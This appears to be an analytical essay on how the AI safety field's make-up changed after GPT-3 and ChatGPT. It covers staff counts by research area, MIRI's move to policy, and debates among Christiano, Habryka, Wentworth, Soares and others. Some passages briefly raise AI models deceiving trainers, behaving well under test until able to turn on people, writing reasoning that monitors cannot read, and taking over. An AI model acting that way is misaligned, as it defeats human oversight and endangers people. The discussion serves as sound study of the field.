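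Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, joined OpenAI for a year in the summer of 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety. Readers of his blog had asked what would persuade him to work on alignment. He answered that money was not the main thing and that he needed a technical question, even a small one, that someone might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson joined after long conversations with Leike and others.

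## 2022–2026: how the make-up of the field changed

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he listed the organizations and estimated how many people each employed, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. His total was 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance and other non-technical work. In September 2025 he counted again and found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people.

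### What the technical people work on

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigns each organization one category and counts its staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The table totals the 604 people at technical organizations that were still active.

| Kind of work | People, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities or behavior ("evals") | 100 | 17% |
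| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, or monitoring its written reasoning | 15 | 2% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning, and AI security | 50 | 8% |
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other theory and smaller topics | 37 | 6% |

If we count none of the mixed group, 369 people, or 61 per cent, work on existing kinds of AI. If we count all of it, the share is 93 per cent. We count people who run evals as working on prosaic AI because they need existing models for their work, although they measure what a model does and don't themselves make it behave better.

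McAleese assigned each organization to a single category, which is crude. All 40 people at Anthropic went under interpretability, although *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by the small research consultancy Arb Research, lists 13 safety teams there. This matters little for the balance between agent foundations and everything else, since none of those teams works on agent foundations.

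Who is counted matters more. A researcher at CHAI told McAleese that his group had about 18 technical people, not the 10 on the list, that the list left out many Chinese groups, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. McAleese agreed that he had used the staff of safety organizations as a stand-in for the field. He had found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool and estimated their size from their websites.

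Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment. This means adjusting a language model after its main training until its answers are closer to what people want, and the teams that prepare a company's models for release do most of it. Adding these people to McAleese's 604 could nearly double the estimated size of the field. But a company needs a model that follows instructions whether or not it worries about catastrophe, so many of them would have the same job even if the field of AI alignment didn't exist.

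### Agent foundations from 2018 to 2025

Earlier counts give a rough series. The 2018–19 row sets MIRI's staff against the 37 researchers elsewhere who focused on safety.

| Date | Agent foundations | Everyone counted | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Up to 30 (all of MIRI's staff) | 67 | Up to 45% | Includes MIRI's support staff, and leaves out 38 part-time researchers elsewhere |
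| September 2022 | 10 (MIRI) | 277 | 4% | Some of the 80 people listed as "other" were also theorists |
| September 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1% | Leaves out most independent researchers |

The 2022 share is the least certain because McAleese's "other" group mixed independent researchers, such as the theorist John Wentworth, with students and trainees. If a quarter of that group worked on agent foundations, the share was 11 per cent. His 2025 list has no such group, so part of the later fall comes from leaving out independent researchers. A generous definition that also includes ARC's theorists, interdisciplinary groups and a few people working on value learning, provably safe AI or brain-like AI raises the 2025 figure to 27 people, or 4 per cent.

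Spending is harder to divide between research approaches because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. Outside the companies, MIRI was the biggest spender in 2019, but by the end of 2022 its last large grant from Open Philanthropy had run out and the same funder was supporting Redwood. We estimate that agent foundations received about 0.7 per cent of the money in 2025, assuming that a theorist costs $150,000 a year and everyone else costs $300,000, the figure AI Impacts once assumed for company researchers. Both costs are guesses, but agent foundations had only eight people, so its share would be tiny under any plausible costs.

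### What the field published

Counts of articles make agent foundations look much bigger. Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment writing from the Alignment Forum and from preprints, and had software group the articles by the similarity of their text. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) describes five groups:

- alignment foundations, which is conceptual and formal groundwork (988 articles);
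- value alignment, on learning what people prefer (670);
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output (593);
- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment (567);
- governance (383).

Foundations made up 31 per cent of the articles in a year when MIRI employed about 4 per cent of the technical researchers. "Foundations" here is broader than agent foundations, which explains some of the gap. Theorists also publish many short forum posts, while an experiment may take a team months and produce a single paper, so counting articles can give a few prolific theorists as much weight as a whole laboratory. McAleese found that about 80 people had posted on the Alignment Forum in the six months before his 2022 count, and that Wentworth had written far more than anyone else.

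The article totals also run from the start of the field, so they can hide a recent change. If 2,000 of the articles had appeared before GPT-3 and 40 per cent of those were on foundations, the same totals would mean that only 16 per cent of later articles were. A smaller puzzle is that the five groups contain 3,201 articles, but the paper's list of forum posts and preprints contains only 2,845.

Arb Research's third annual review covers the year to the end of November 2025. Arb processed every alignment preprint it could find and all Alignment Forum posts, then kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Adding up the entries under each heading gives roughly 200 on interpretability, 180 on evals and 65 on theory of all kinds. Agent foundations has only 10 entries, or 30 (about 4 per cent of the total) including three neighboring agendas: agents that modify themselves, how different minds come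 to share concepts, and a mathematical theory of learning agents.

The reviewers spent about two hours on each topic and acknowledged that they mostly capture publishable work, so they undercount early-stage theory. They also list some works under several headings. One group in the review reported that the titles given for its three publications did not exist, although the links were correct. Such errors make the exact totals unreliable, but they would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 30 entries and the 380 on interpretability and evals.

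### Newcomers or converts?

The backgrounds of Open Philanthropy's grant recipients and Anthropic's early staff suggest that prosaic alignment grew mainly through newcomers. The counts fit that explanation far better than theorists switching to prosaic work in large numbers.

At most 30 people worked at MIRI in late 2019. If all of them, including the office staff, had moved to prosaic alignment, they would make up 5 per cent of the 596 people who worked on something other than agent foundations in 2025. The 2018 tally found 75 full-time and part-time researchers elsewhere. If all of them were also among the 596, that would still leave 491 people, or 82 per cent, who came from neither group.

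Some of those 491 were probably doing similar work in 2018 without anyone counting them. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded that year, has 20 people on the 2025 list but does not appear on the 2022 list. But an academic whom McAleese missed in 2022 and found in 2025 did not switch from agent foundations either.

The fall in agent foundations' share can be divided in the same way. If all 30 people had stayed and everyone else had still arrived, the share would have dropped from 45 to 5 per cent, rather than to about 1 per cent. Newcomers therefore account for more than nine tenths of the fall, and departures for the rest. Agent foundations also gained people after GPT-3. Two of the three groups that McAleese lists under it, Dovetail Research and Orthogonal, began in 2022 and 2023 and account for six of the eight researchers.

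The figures do suggest a shift within prosaic research. In 2019 much of the machine-learning safety work used game-playing agents. By 2025 McAleese put 29 people in his reinforcement learning safety category, and most researchers whose subject he could identify were studying language models or the internals of neural networks. Publicity about scaling could have encouraged that shift, but so could the fact that language models had become the most capable systems available to study.

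### MIRI leaves technical research

MIRI made the largest move away from agent foundations, toward policy rather than prosaic alignment. Its January 2024 strategy update put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

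*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical side, which had 10 people, as closed in 2024, and separately lists MIRI as a non-technical advocacy group with five people. Those 10 people leaving agent foundations changed the number of theorists more than any essay on scaling is known to have done.

MIRI's turn fits its leaders' pessimism, since 2020, about both their own research and other people's. To someone this pessimistic, news that existing methods might soon lead to AGI is a reason to try to stop its development. Publicity about scaling could therefore have pushed a theorist out of agent foundations without producing any prosaic research.

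Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to prosaic work elsewhere, and by 2025 he led a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's alignment methods work. The move changed his employer more than the direction of his research.

### Possible causes, in order of date

If most of the change came from newcomers, several events may have drawn them to the field. GPT-3 and the essays about it came out within weeks of each other, then companies began hiring, and ChatGPT followed two and a half years after GPT-3. The table's counts of groups come from the founding years in McAleese's 2025 list.

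| Development | Date | Change one would expect | What the counts contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper and API | May–June 2020 | Machine-learning researchers turn to the safety of language models | 26 groups began in 2020–22, all but three of them in 2021 or 2022 |
| Essays and forum posts on scaling | From June 2020 | Readers, including theorists, move sooner than people who had only heard of GPT-3 | No comparison of readers with other researchers |
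| Hiring by AI companies | From 2021 | Growth in company safety teams | Anthropic from 15 to 40 people and DeepMind from 20 to 30 between 2022 and 2025; OpenAI from 20 to 15 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | New groups, and government bodies, from 2023 | 30 groups began in 2023–25 and employed 243 people in 2025 |

The 26 groups founded in 2020–22 employed 247 people in 2025, about as many as the groups founded later. ChatGPT came out too late to explain their founding, except possibly for one that started in the last weeks of 2022, but it may explain much of their later growth. Apart Research, which runs short research projects for newcomers, grew from 4 people in 2022 to 30 in 2025, and Anthropic's safety staff more than doubled over the same period.

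Company hiring had commercial causes as well as safety ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all growing fast, and a safety team can grow with its company without becoming more important. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI developers. Companies also hired several people who had taken part in the earlier debate, including Leo Gao, who was at OpenAI by 2025, and Holden Karnofsky, who was at Anthropic by then.

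#### How much did ChatGPT add?

McAleese fitted his 2022 model to data from before ChatGPT, so comparing its forecast with later counts is one way to estimate ChatGPT's effect. The model predicted 484 technical people for 2025, and he found 604. ChatGPT could account for the extra 120. However, his 2025 list includes 143 people at groups that already existed by 2022 but that his earlier list of technical organizations did not name. He may have counted some of them under "other", but the longer list could still account for most or all of the surplus.

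Growth rates also show little sign of a break. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the number of people in technical safety groups had risen from about 30 in 2017 to 100, which works out to 27 per cent a year. McAleese's two counts imply about 30 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. A single rate of 21 per cent a year best fits his graph for the whole period from 2010 to 2025. The graph looks nearly flat until 2020 and steep afterwards, as any steady percentage growth would.

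The change around 2023 is clearer in non-technical work. McAleese found that its growth accelerated then, and the number of Google Scholar profiles with an "AI governance" label rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. The largest new employers were public bodies. The European AI Office has 50 people on his list, and the British government's AI Security Institute has 25 in governance and 50 in technical work. Ministers seem far more likely to have reacted to a product that millions of their voters were using than to forum posts about scaling laws.

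His estimate of a fivefold rise in non-technical staff is still too high, because the 2025 list includes several institutes with a much broader focus. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge told him that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on governing transformative AI.

#### "The secret is out"

*Just Pivot to AI*, an EA Forum post from early 2023, argued while the change was happening that ChatGPT was the cause. It said the scaling hypothesis had remained a "secret", the investor Peter Thiel's term for an important truth that few people accept, even though the proof was public. According to the post, ChatGPT finally convinced researchers at Meta that scaled-up prosaic AI might surpass human intelligence, and the company held internal meetings to sound the alarm. The post added that DeepMind had also believed that AGI would need many fundamental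 advances.

The post gives no source for the meetings and overstates how secret the idea was by then. Gwern had noted in May 2022 that DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritizing scaling. The post itself quotes Anthropic, whose founders said they had thought very rapid progress likely since discovering scaling laws in 2019. They had grown more confident as models overcame obstacles such as logical reasoning and handling images. Their own results, and then other models, convinced them well before ChatGPT.

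The claim about Meta is more plausible, and it agrees with Gwern's later view that ChatGPT was the industry's Sputnik moment. If it is right, one of the richest companies in the field remained unconvinced after two and a half years of public argument. That suggests the essays did less to start a race than their critics feared. It also makes it harder to believe that the essays moved many safety researchers toward prosaic AI, though researchers who read LessWrong were a more receptive audience than Meta's managers.

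The writer had believed in scaling since 2020 or soon after, and until shortly before the post had told people "absolutely do not work on AI", because any impressive project might convince more people that scaling worked. Once ChatGPT had convinced them anyway, avoiding AI work no longer served that purpose, and trying to steer AI in a good direction seemed worthwhile. For people like this, ChatGPT mattered because it removed their reason to keep quiet.

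### What evidence would point to the essays?

Timing alone cannot separate the effect of Gwern's essay from that of GPT-3, since his newsletter was circulating within six days of the paper. Annual counts are far too coarse to distinguish them, and the 2022 history is even less precise because McAleese assumed that each organization had gained the same number of people every year since its founding. If 20 readers of Gwern had joined existing teams in the summer of 2020, McAleese's curve would have spread them evenly over all the years since those teams were founded.

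Gao's post is a better candidate because it came a year after GPT-3 and was addressed to alignment researchers. If work on his specific suggestions, such as searching for human values inside GPT-2, rose sharply in the second half of 2021, that would be evidence of the post's influence. The evidence would be stronger if the rise were larger among Alignment Forum readers than among university researchers who worked on language models but didn't read the forum. Both groups knew about GPT-3, so GPT-3 alone could not explain the difference. Even then, Cotra's proposal and Open Philanthropy's request for proposals could also have contributed, since they appeared in the same year and reached many of the same people.

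The most direct evidence would come from asking people who entered the field between June 2020 and November 2022 what they had read, when they read it, and what they would otherwise have done. Training programmes such as MATS could check the answers against what applicants wrote at the time, since people may remember events as simpler than they were. Jones's diary is valuable because it was also written at the time, but it describes only one person.

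Without such records, an effect large enough to matter could easily go unnoticed. The ten researchers who move a year early in the earlier example would make up less than 4 per cent of the field as McAleese counted it in 2022. His range for that count was 99 to 558. At the 28 per cent annual growth he estimated, the field was gaining ten people about every seven weeks.

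## 2023–2026: later judgments on the shift and on speaking openly

By 2023 most alignment research was prosaic, whatever part the essays played in that. Some of the people who had helped cause the change then argued with its critics over whether it had done any good.

### Christiano defends his own work

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widely used product of prosaic alignment. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers. Developers train a second network to predict those judgments, then adjust the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and by mid-2023 RLHF was also a key part of training GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

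Christiano had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very capable AI. People can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on anything as expensive as human judgment, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He thought the way to get people working on them was to build the simple version first, because researchers learn more from failures they have seen and most audiences have little patience for speculative faults in an untried method. Debate and similar proposals also need RLHF's basic machinery.

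According to Christiano, OpenAI's alignment researchers turned to language models before GPT-3 existed. In mid-2017 he and a colleague built a first version with a language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was even more convinced that language models were the right systems to study. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019. When he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and led the work on summaries that Cotra later used as her model.

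One objection to RLHF is that it made AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that companies could have got most of the benefit in other ways, such as training a model to imitate good answers. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He put his effect at a few tenths of a per cent, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three and a half years is about four days.

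He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this with opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. Companies would underestimate their models for longer, he argued, and then catch up faster. He much preferred that the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company that has already spent so much has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

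Christiano found another objection more persuasive. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well with models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have studied something else until companies adopted RLHF for their own reasons. He had expected debate, and methods that split a hard question into easy ones, to start giving interesting results on one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. This weakens the case for moving people to prosaic work in 2020, since for the next two years they had no models strong enough for the experiments he most wanted.

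### The $10 billion argument

Oliver Habryka, who had decided in 2020 that it was safe to feature Jones's post about an overhang, was much more concerned about RLHF. In comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

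Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI designed it for conversation with ordinary users and made it easy to try. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also complained that if one gave similar credit to the transformer, OpenAI's existence and Google's decisions, the total would far exceed the entire change in AI investment. Another reader pointed out that credit can legitimately add up to more than the total, because if a company needed both of its founders to exist, each can be credited with its whole existence.

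Habryka and Christiano then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka had been counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the extra money would go directly into building AGI, and partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

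In a field of 400 people, each lost week is about eight researcher-years of work. At the top of Christiano's range, the loss is three times what the field would gain if ten researchers moved a year early, and at the top of Habryka's it is 12 times. But ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and no essay about scaling had an audience nearly as large.

Habryka soon saw new evidence in Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine and that was hostile to some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a product without RLHF was "economically unviable". One reader thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that some earlier models without RLHF did not. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so Sydney did little to settle the argument.

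Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have, so his defence failed either way. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He added that if the work did some harm, people still had to compare it with the benefits.

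Christiano thought that people who joined AI companies out of concern for safety and then helped train language models were a better target for his critics than RLHF. That criticism applies to Anthropic's founders and to Jones, who built infrastructure there. It also applies to publicity, if readers alarmed by an essay went to work at the companies they were worried about.

### Sharing what models can do

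Six months later, Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people should publish tests of existing AI systems, the results, and frank descriptions of the systems' strengths and weaknesses, even if this attracts more investment. He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, a team he had helped start, which tested whether models were becoming dangerous, but he spoke only for himself. He would also publish small tips for building agents (systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps) if a description of the results would make little sense without them.

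Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond mostly to evidence of dangerous abilities. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that sharing such information did 5 to 10 times as much good as it did harm by speeding up AI.

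One reason he thought the harm was small is that faster progress now should mean slower progress later, once developers have used up the easy improvements. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day of safety work would be worth twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On these numbers the field breaks even, because it loses a day now and gains half a day that counts double. But he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, which puts the result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days.

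His other main reason was that the people pushing AI forward already knew what their models could do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. This was plausible in 2023, but it does not describe 2020, when Gwern thought the leaders of Google's laboratories most needed convincing. Christiano might not have minded if Gwern had convinced them. He wrote that the world would probably be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, because further scaling would then have been more difficult and regulating it would have been easier.

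None of these arguments depends on changing what safety researchers work on, and neither did Habryka's reasons for featuring Jones's post. Habryka still favored openness in 2023, when he wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing this information was good overall.

Habryka did reject Christiano's claim that agents built from language models are a fairly safe kind of AI. Christiano liked them because they divide a task into steps that people can read and check. Habryka expected companies to train whole agents by trial and error on long, complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. In later comments, one reader cited experiments in which models were still bad at combining several facts without writing out the steps. Habryka pointed to strange passages in the written reasoning of a model from DeepSeek, a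 Chinese company. People can monitor a model's reasoning if the model needs to write it out, which the reader's evidence addressed, and if the writing stays readable, which Habryka's addressed.

A further reply treated what would have happened anyway as the most important question. Its example was ChaosGPT, a language-model agent that someone had told to destroy humanity. Testing a careful imitation first is clearly an improvement if people were going to build such an agent soon, but building one is probably a bad idea if nobody would have thought of it. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, but the first seems much closer to the truth for scaling after GPT-3.

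### Did researchers choose the easy problems?

In December 2024, the theorist John Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that he had more or less given up hope for the field. He began with a joke Jones had told in 2020, about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight. Unlike Jones, Wentworth was sure that the keys were in the dark, and that most safety researchers were working on problems they could solve instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survived.

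He explained this with two imaginary newcomers who each get a few months of funding. Alice tries to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check it, the problem ARC had studied. She learns why this is so hard, sees that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, produces a small result and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem is important.

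Wentworth thought companies chose their ideas in a similar way. In his example, an executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety plan consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, while Paul's view allows for some racing, so the executive adopts Paul's view.

Neither process requires publicity about scaling. Cotra had recommended experiments on existing models partly because funders could judge them more easily. In Wentworth's model, being easy to judge is an advantage even for work of little value. A 2020 commenter on Jones's post had imagined outsiders taking over alignment as they had taken over nanotechnology, keeping the name but changing the subject. Wentworth thought something like this had happened, but through selection rather than a takeover.

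Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, because he thought ordinary science undergraduates, who often came through university effective altruism clubs, could not make progress on the hard problems. Yet nine of the 12 doctorates among Anthropic's early technical staff were in physics, and those people went into prosaic work. Wentworth also wanted his recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and Anthropic's example suggests that this separation would matter more than their degrees.

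Wentworth's post tries to explain why most of the field was working on the wrong problems. He assumed this was true and referred doubters to other essays, though many of his readers disputed it. Leo Gao, who had suggested prosaic projects to alignment researchers in 2021, agreed that most prosaic work was of the kind Wentworth described, but thought he was comparing the field with an impossible ideal. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Gao recalled language researchers who had insisted for years that neural networks imitated understanding without making any progress toward it. He added that most research in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway.

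Wentworth replied that in alignment the poor work was also the most successful. He proposed asking whether a result would still be useful after somebody had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed. Gao said nobody in 2019 could have known whether GPT-2 would pass this test, and suggested the same might be true of interpretability. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. This was a large exception to his criticism, since interpretability made up a fifth of technical safety work in 2025. He did not count it as prosaic alignment, although it studies existing neural networks, so the dispute was partly about terminology.

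Other readers thought theorists shared the blame. A researcher once supported by MIRI wrote that the institute's pessimism had sapped people's motivation, and that when it all but declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Someone else wrote that theorists had no reliable way to tell whether they were making useful progress, and quoted Connor Leahy, whose group had released free models for safety research in 2021. Leahy had said that "humans are really, really bad at doing long chains of abstract reasoning" unless they keep checking their conclusions against reality.

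About a year later, when LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2024, they still disagreed about Wentworth's. One reviewer, who marked it down, wrote that the field was growing every year, including agent foundations, and that much of what Wentworth criticized was a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another liked his account of recruitment but thought people with good judgment could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

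### What experiments on weaker systems can't settle

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) was more pessimistic than Wentworth because he thought even good technical work would probably come too late. He argued that researchers have to understand how an AI works before they can aim it at a goal. He expected them to find a mess of accidental tricks, and thought anyone who untangled it could also make the system more capable. He guessed that the first big capability gains would come before the first big alignment gains.

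If he is right, recruiting more people to prosaic alignment could do harm even when their research goes well. But this was a prediction, and Christiano had estimated that safety research accounts for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

Soares also doubted that governments could tell a real solution from a false one. Companies were already using "alignment" to mean that a model avoids offensive words, and officials would hear from many experts with incompatible reasons for believing their own systems were safe.

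His last obstacle is the most direct challenge to experiments on existing models. Suppose a country considers making Bob its dictator and first tests him as pretend dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that could really take over would likewise be in a situation that no laboratory test had reproduced. Researchers would have to rely on a theory of how it thinks, and the theory would have to be right the first time. Newton's laws passed countless tests, he noted, but a spacecraft steered by them at close to the speed of light would still go off course.

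Christiano had partly answered this in his defence of RLHF. He said most arguments of this kind apply to systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He saw it as an open question for experiments whether AI will learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, and he thought the existing arguments could justify a 50 per cent probability of such deception but not 90. If the trouble starts well above human level, researchers could use fairly capable AI to prepare for it. One of Soares's readers added that the Wright brothers worked out how to steer an aircraft only after they had built gliders good enough to practise on. That supports building systems in order to learn about them, but a glider crash did not endanger everyone else.

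### Slow projects and fast ones

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who had worked at MIRI, objected in 2023 to how widely the field had come to assume that AGI was near. He gave a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075. He thought large language models had learned partial concepts from enormous amounts of text but could not rework them to fit new situations as people do. He also thought progress would need new ideas about intelligence, and that adding researchers would do little to speed it up because each insight depends on others.

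In the earlier example based on Christiano's figures, prosaic work accounts for between 24 and 53 per cent of the total value, if all of the probability of early AI is assigned to prosaic AI. He would have put the share lower, because he thought nobody could solve alignment within five years. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote, and many people would now put the probability of early AI higher.

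His argument about funding holds even if his timelines are wrong. Suppose every funder correctly believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and each pays for only the few projects at the top of its list. A project that would help only after 30 years never reaches the top of any list, so it gets nothing, although all the funders think some money should go to it. People then stop proposing such projects. The long-term project he favored was research on raising human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment later. He was also reluctant to publish probabilities, because people copy one another's estimates and then mistake agreement for evidence. Cotra had noticed similar pressure in 2022, when nearly everyone around her said her timelines were too long.

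Publicity about scaling could add to this problem. If someone adopts the estimate of a friend who read Gwern, instead of reading him and working out her own, her move toward prosaic work adds no evidence that the move is right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made nearly the opposite complaint that year. He estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 other machine-learning researchers. OpenAI's team for aligning systems smarter than people had about seven members, in a company of about 400. Many alignment researchers, he wrote, did theory with little connection to real models. Most of the others, he thought, did work only loosely related to alignment, or worked on methods such as RLHF that would fail once people could no longer judge what an AI was doing.

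Aschenbrenner's complaint went beyond MIRI, which had only about 4 per cent of technical researchers in McAleese's 2022 count. He thought Christiano, who had made the case for prosaic alignment, was now trying to solve it with overcomplicated mathematical proofs. He compared interpretability with doing basic particle physics when somebody was about to switch on a nuclear reactor. He wanted experiments such as testing, on current models, a method that might still work when the AI knows more than its supervisors. A researcher can work on prosaic AI without running such experiments. By that standard, little redirection had taken place nearly three years after GPT-3.

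He wanted billion-dollar projects modeled on the American effort to develop a Covid vaccine. He was optimistic because researchers could now test ideas about alignment, and so little effort had gone into it that the lack of progress proved almost nothing. A reader answered that this optimism was dangerous, because companies and governments have less reason to slow down if they believe that clever people are about to solve alignment, even if no solution ever comes.

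Aschenbrenner thought the companies' plan to use somewhat trustworthy AI to help align its successors was the closest thing to a real plan, although he found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one. The value of today's prosaic research depends heavily on that plan. In a later online discussion, two people offered what they called guesses about how much such research could help. One, a safety researcher, thought that a very well executed programme of ordinary machine-learning research, much of it done with powerful AI, could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 50 to 5 per cent. The other thought a 90 per cent reduction was impossible because the methods would tend to fail together. He added that people supervising AI researchers would have to catch work that looked good but was wrong.

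### How much can one writer cause?

Nearly everyone in these disputes assumed that one person's decision to speak, or to publish a method, could noticeably change the course of AI. Another critic argued that people around MIRI had carried this assumption too far, treating information hazards as if science advanced through lone geniuses and one leaked idea could be a disaster. He thought most fields advance through thousands of people who build on one another's results, so secrecy would delay AI very little while depriving the much smaller group of alignment researchers of criticism and new members. He pointed out that if physicists in 1905 had shared their work only among professors, Einstein, then a patent clerk, could not have contributed.

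Some readers thought a few ideas do depend on a few people. Their example was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s and surprised most of his colleagues. They contrasted him with the inventors of the transistor, who had rivals close behind.

Like the transistor, scaling looks like an idea that others would soon have found anyway. Microsoft and Nvidia were building larger language models before GPT-3. Christiano also noted that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it helps to have a model write out its reasoning. But Gao recalled that the scaling laws paper went almost unnoticed when it came out, and that even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. So even when an idea is available to everyone, somebody may still need to point it out.

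The critic's argument reduces the harm that readers feared from the essays in 2020, but it reduces the benefit in the same way. Suppose GPT-3 alone would have persuaded the same ten safety researchers three months after an essay did, instead of a year after. The field then gains two and a half researcher-years of prosaic work instead of ten. If companies also needed only a quarter as long to find out for themselves, the harm shrinks by the same proportion, and the ratio of benefit to harm doesn't change. So someone who says the essays were harmless because Google would have learned about scaling anyway can't also give them full credit for redirecting researchers who read the same news.

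The two effects need not shrink equally. By Aschenbrenner's figures, ten converts were 3 per cent of the alignment field and 0.01 per cent of the rest of machine learning, so an essay that reached both groups could have a far larger proportional effect on the smaller one. But a single convert who controlled a company's budget could matter more than all ten, and the safety researchers were also more likely to have read the GPT-3 paper themselves.

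There is little sign that the essays persuaded the machine learning field as a whole. Gwern wrote in 2022 that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" that most deep learning researchers ignored and many disliked. In notes he added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* as late as 2025, he reviewed several of his forecasts, including those about music, robots and chatbots, but did not say whether his essay had changed anyone's safety research.
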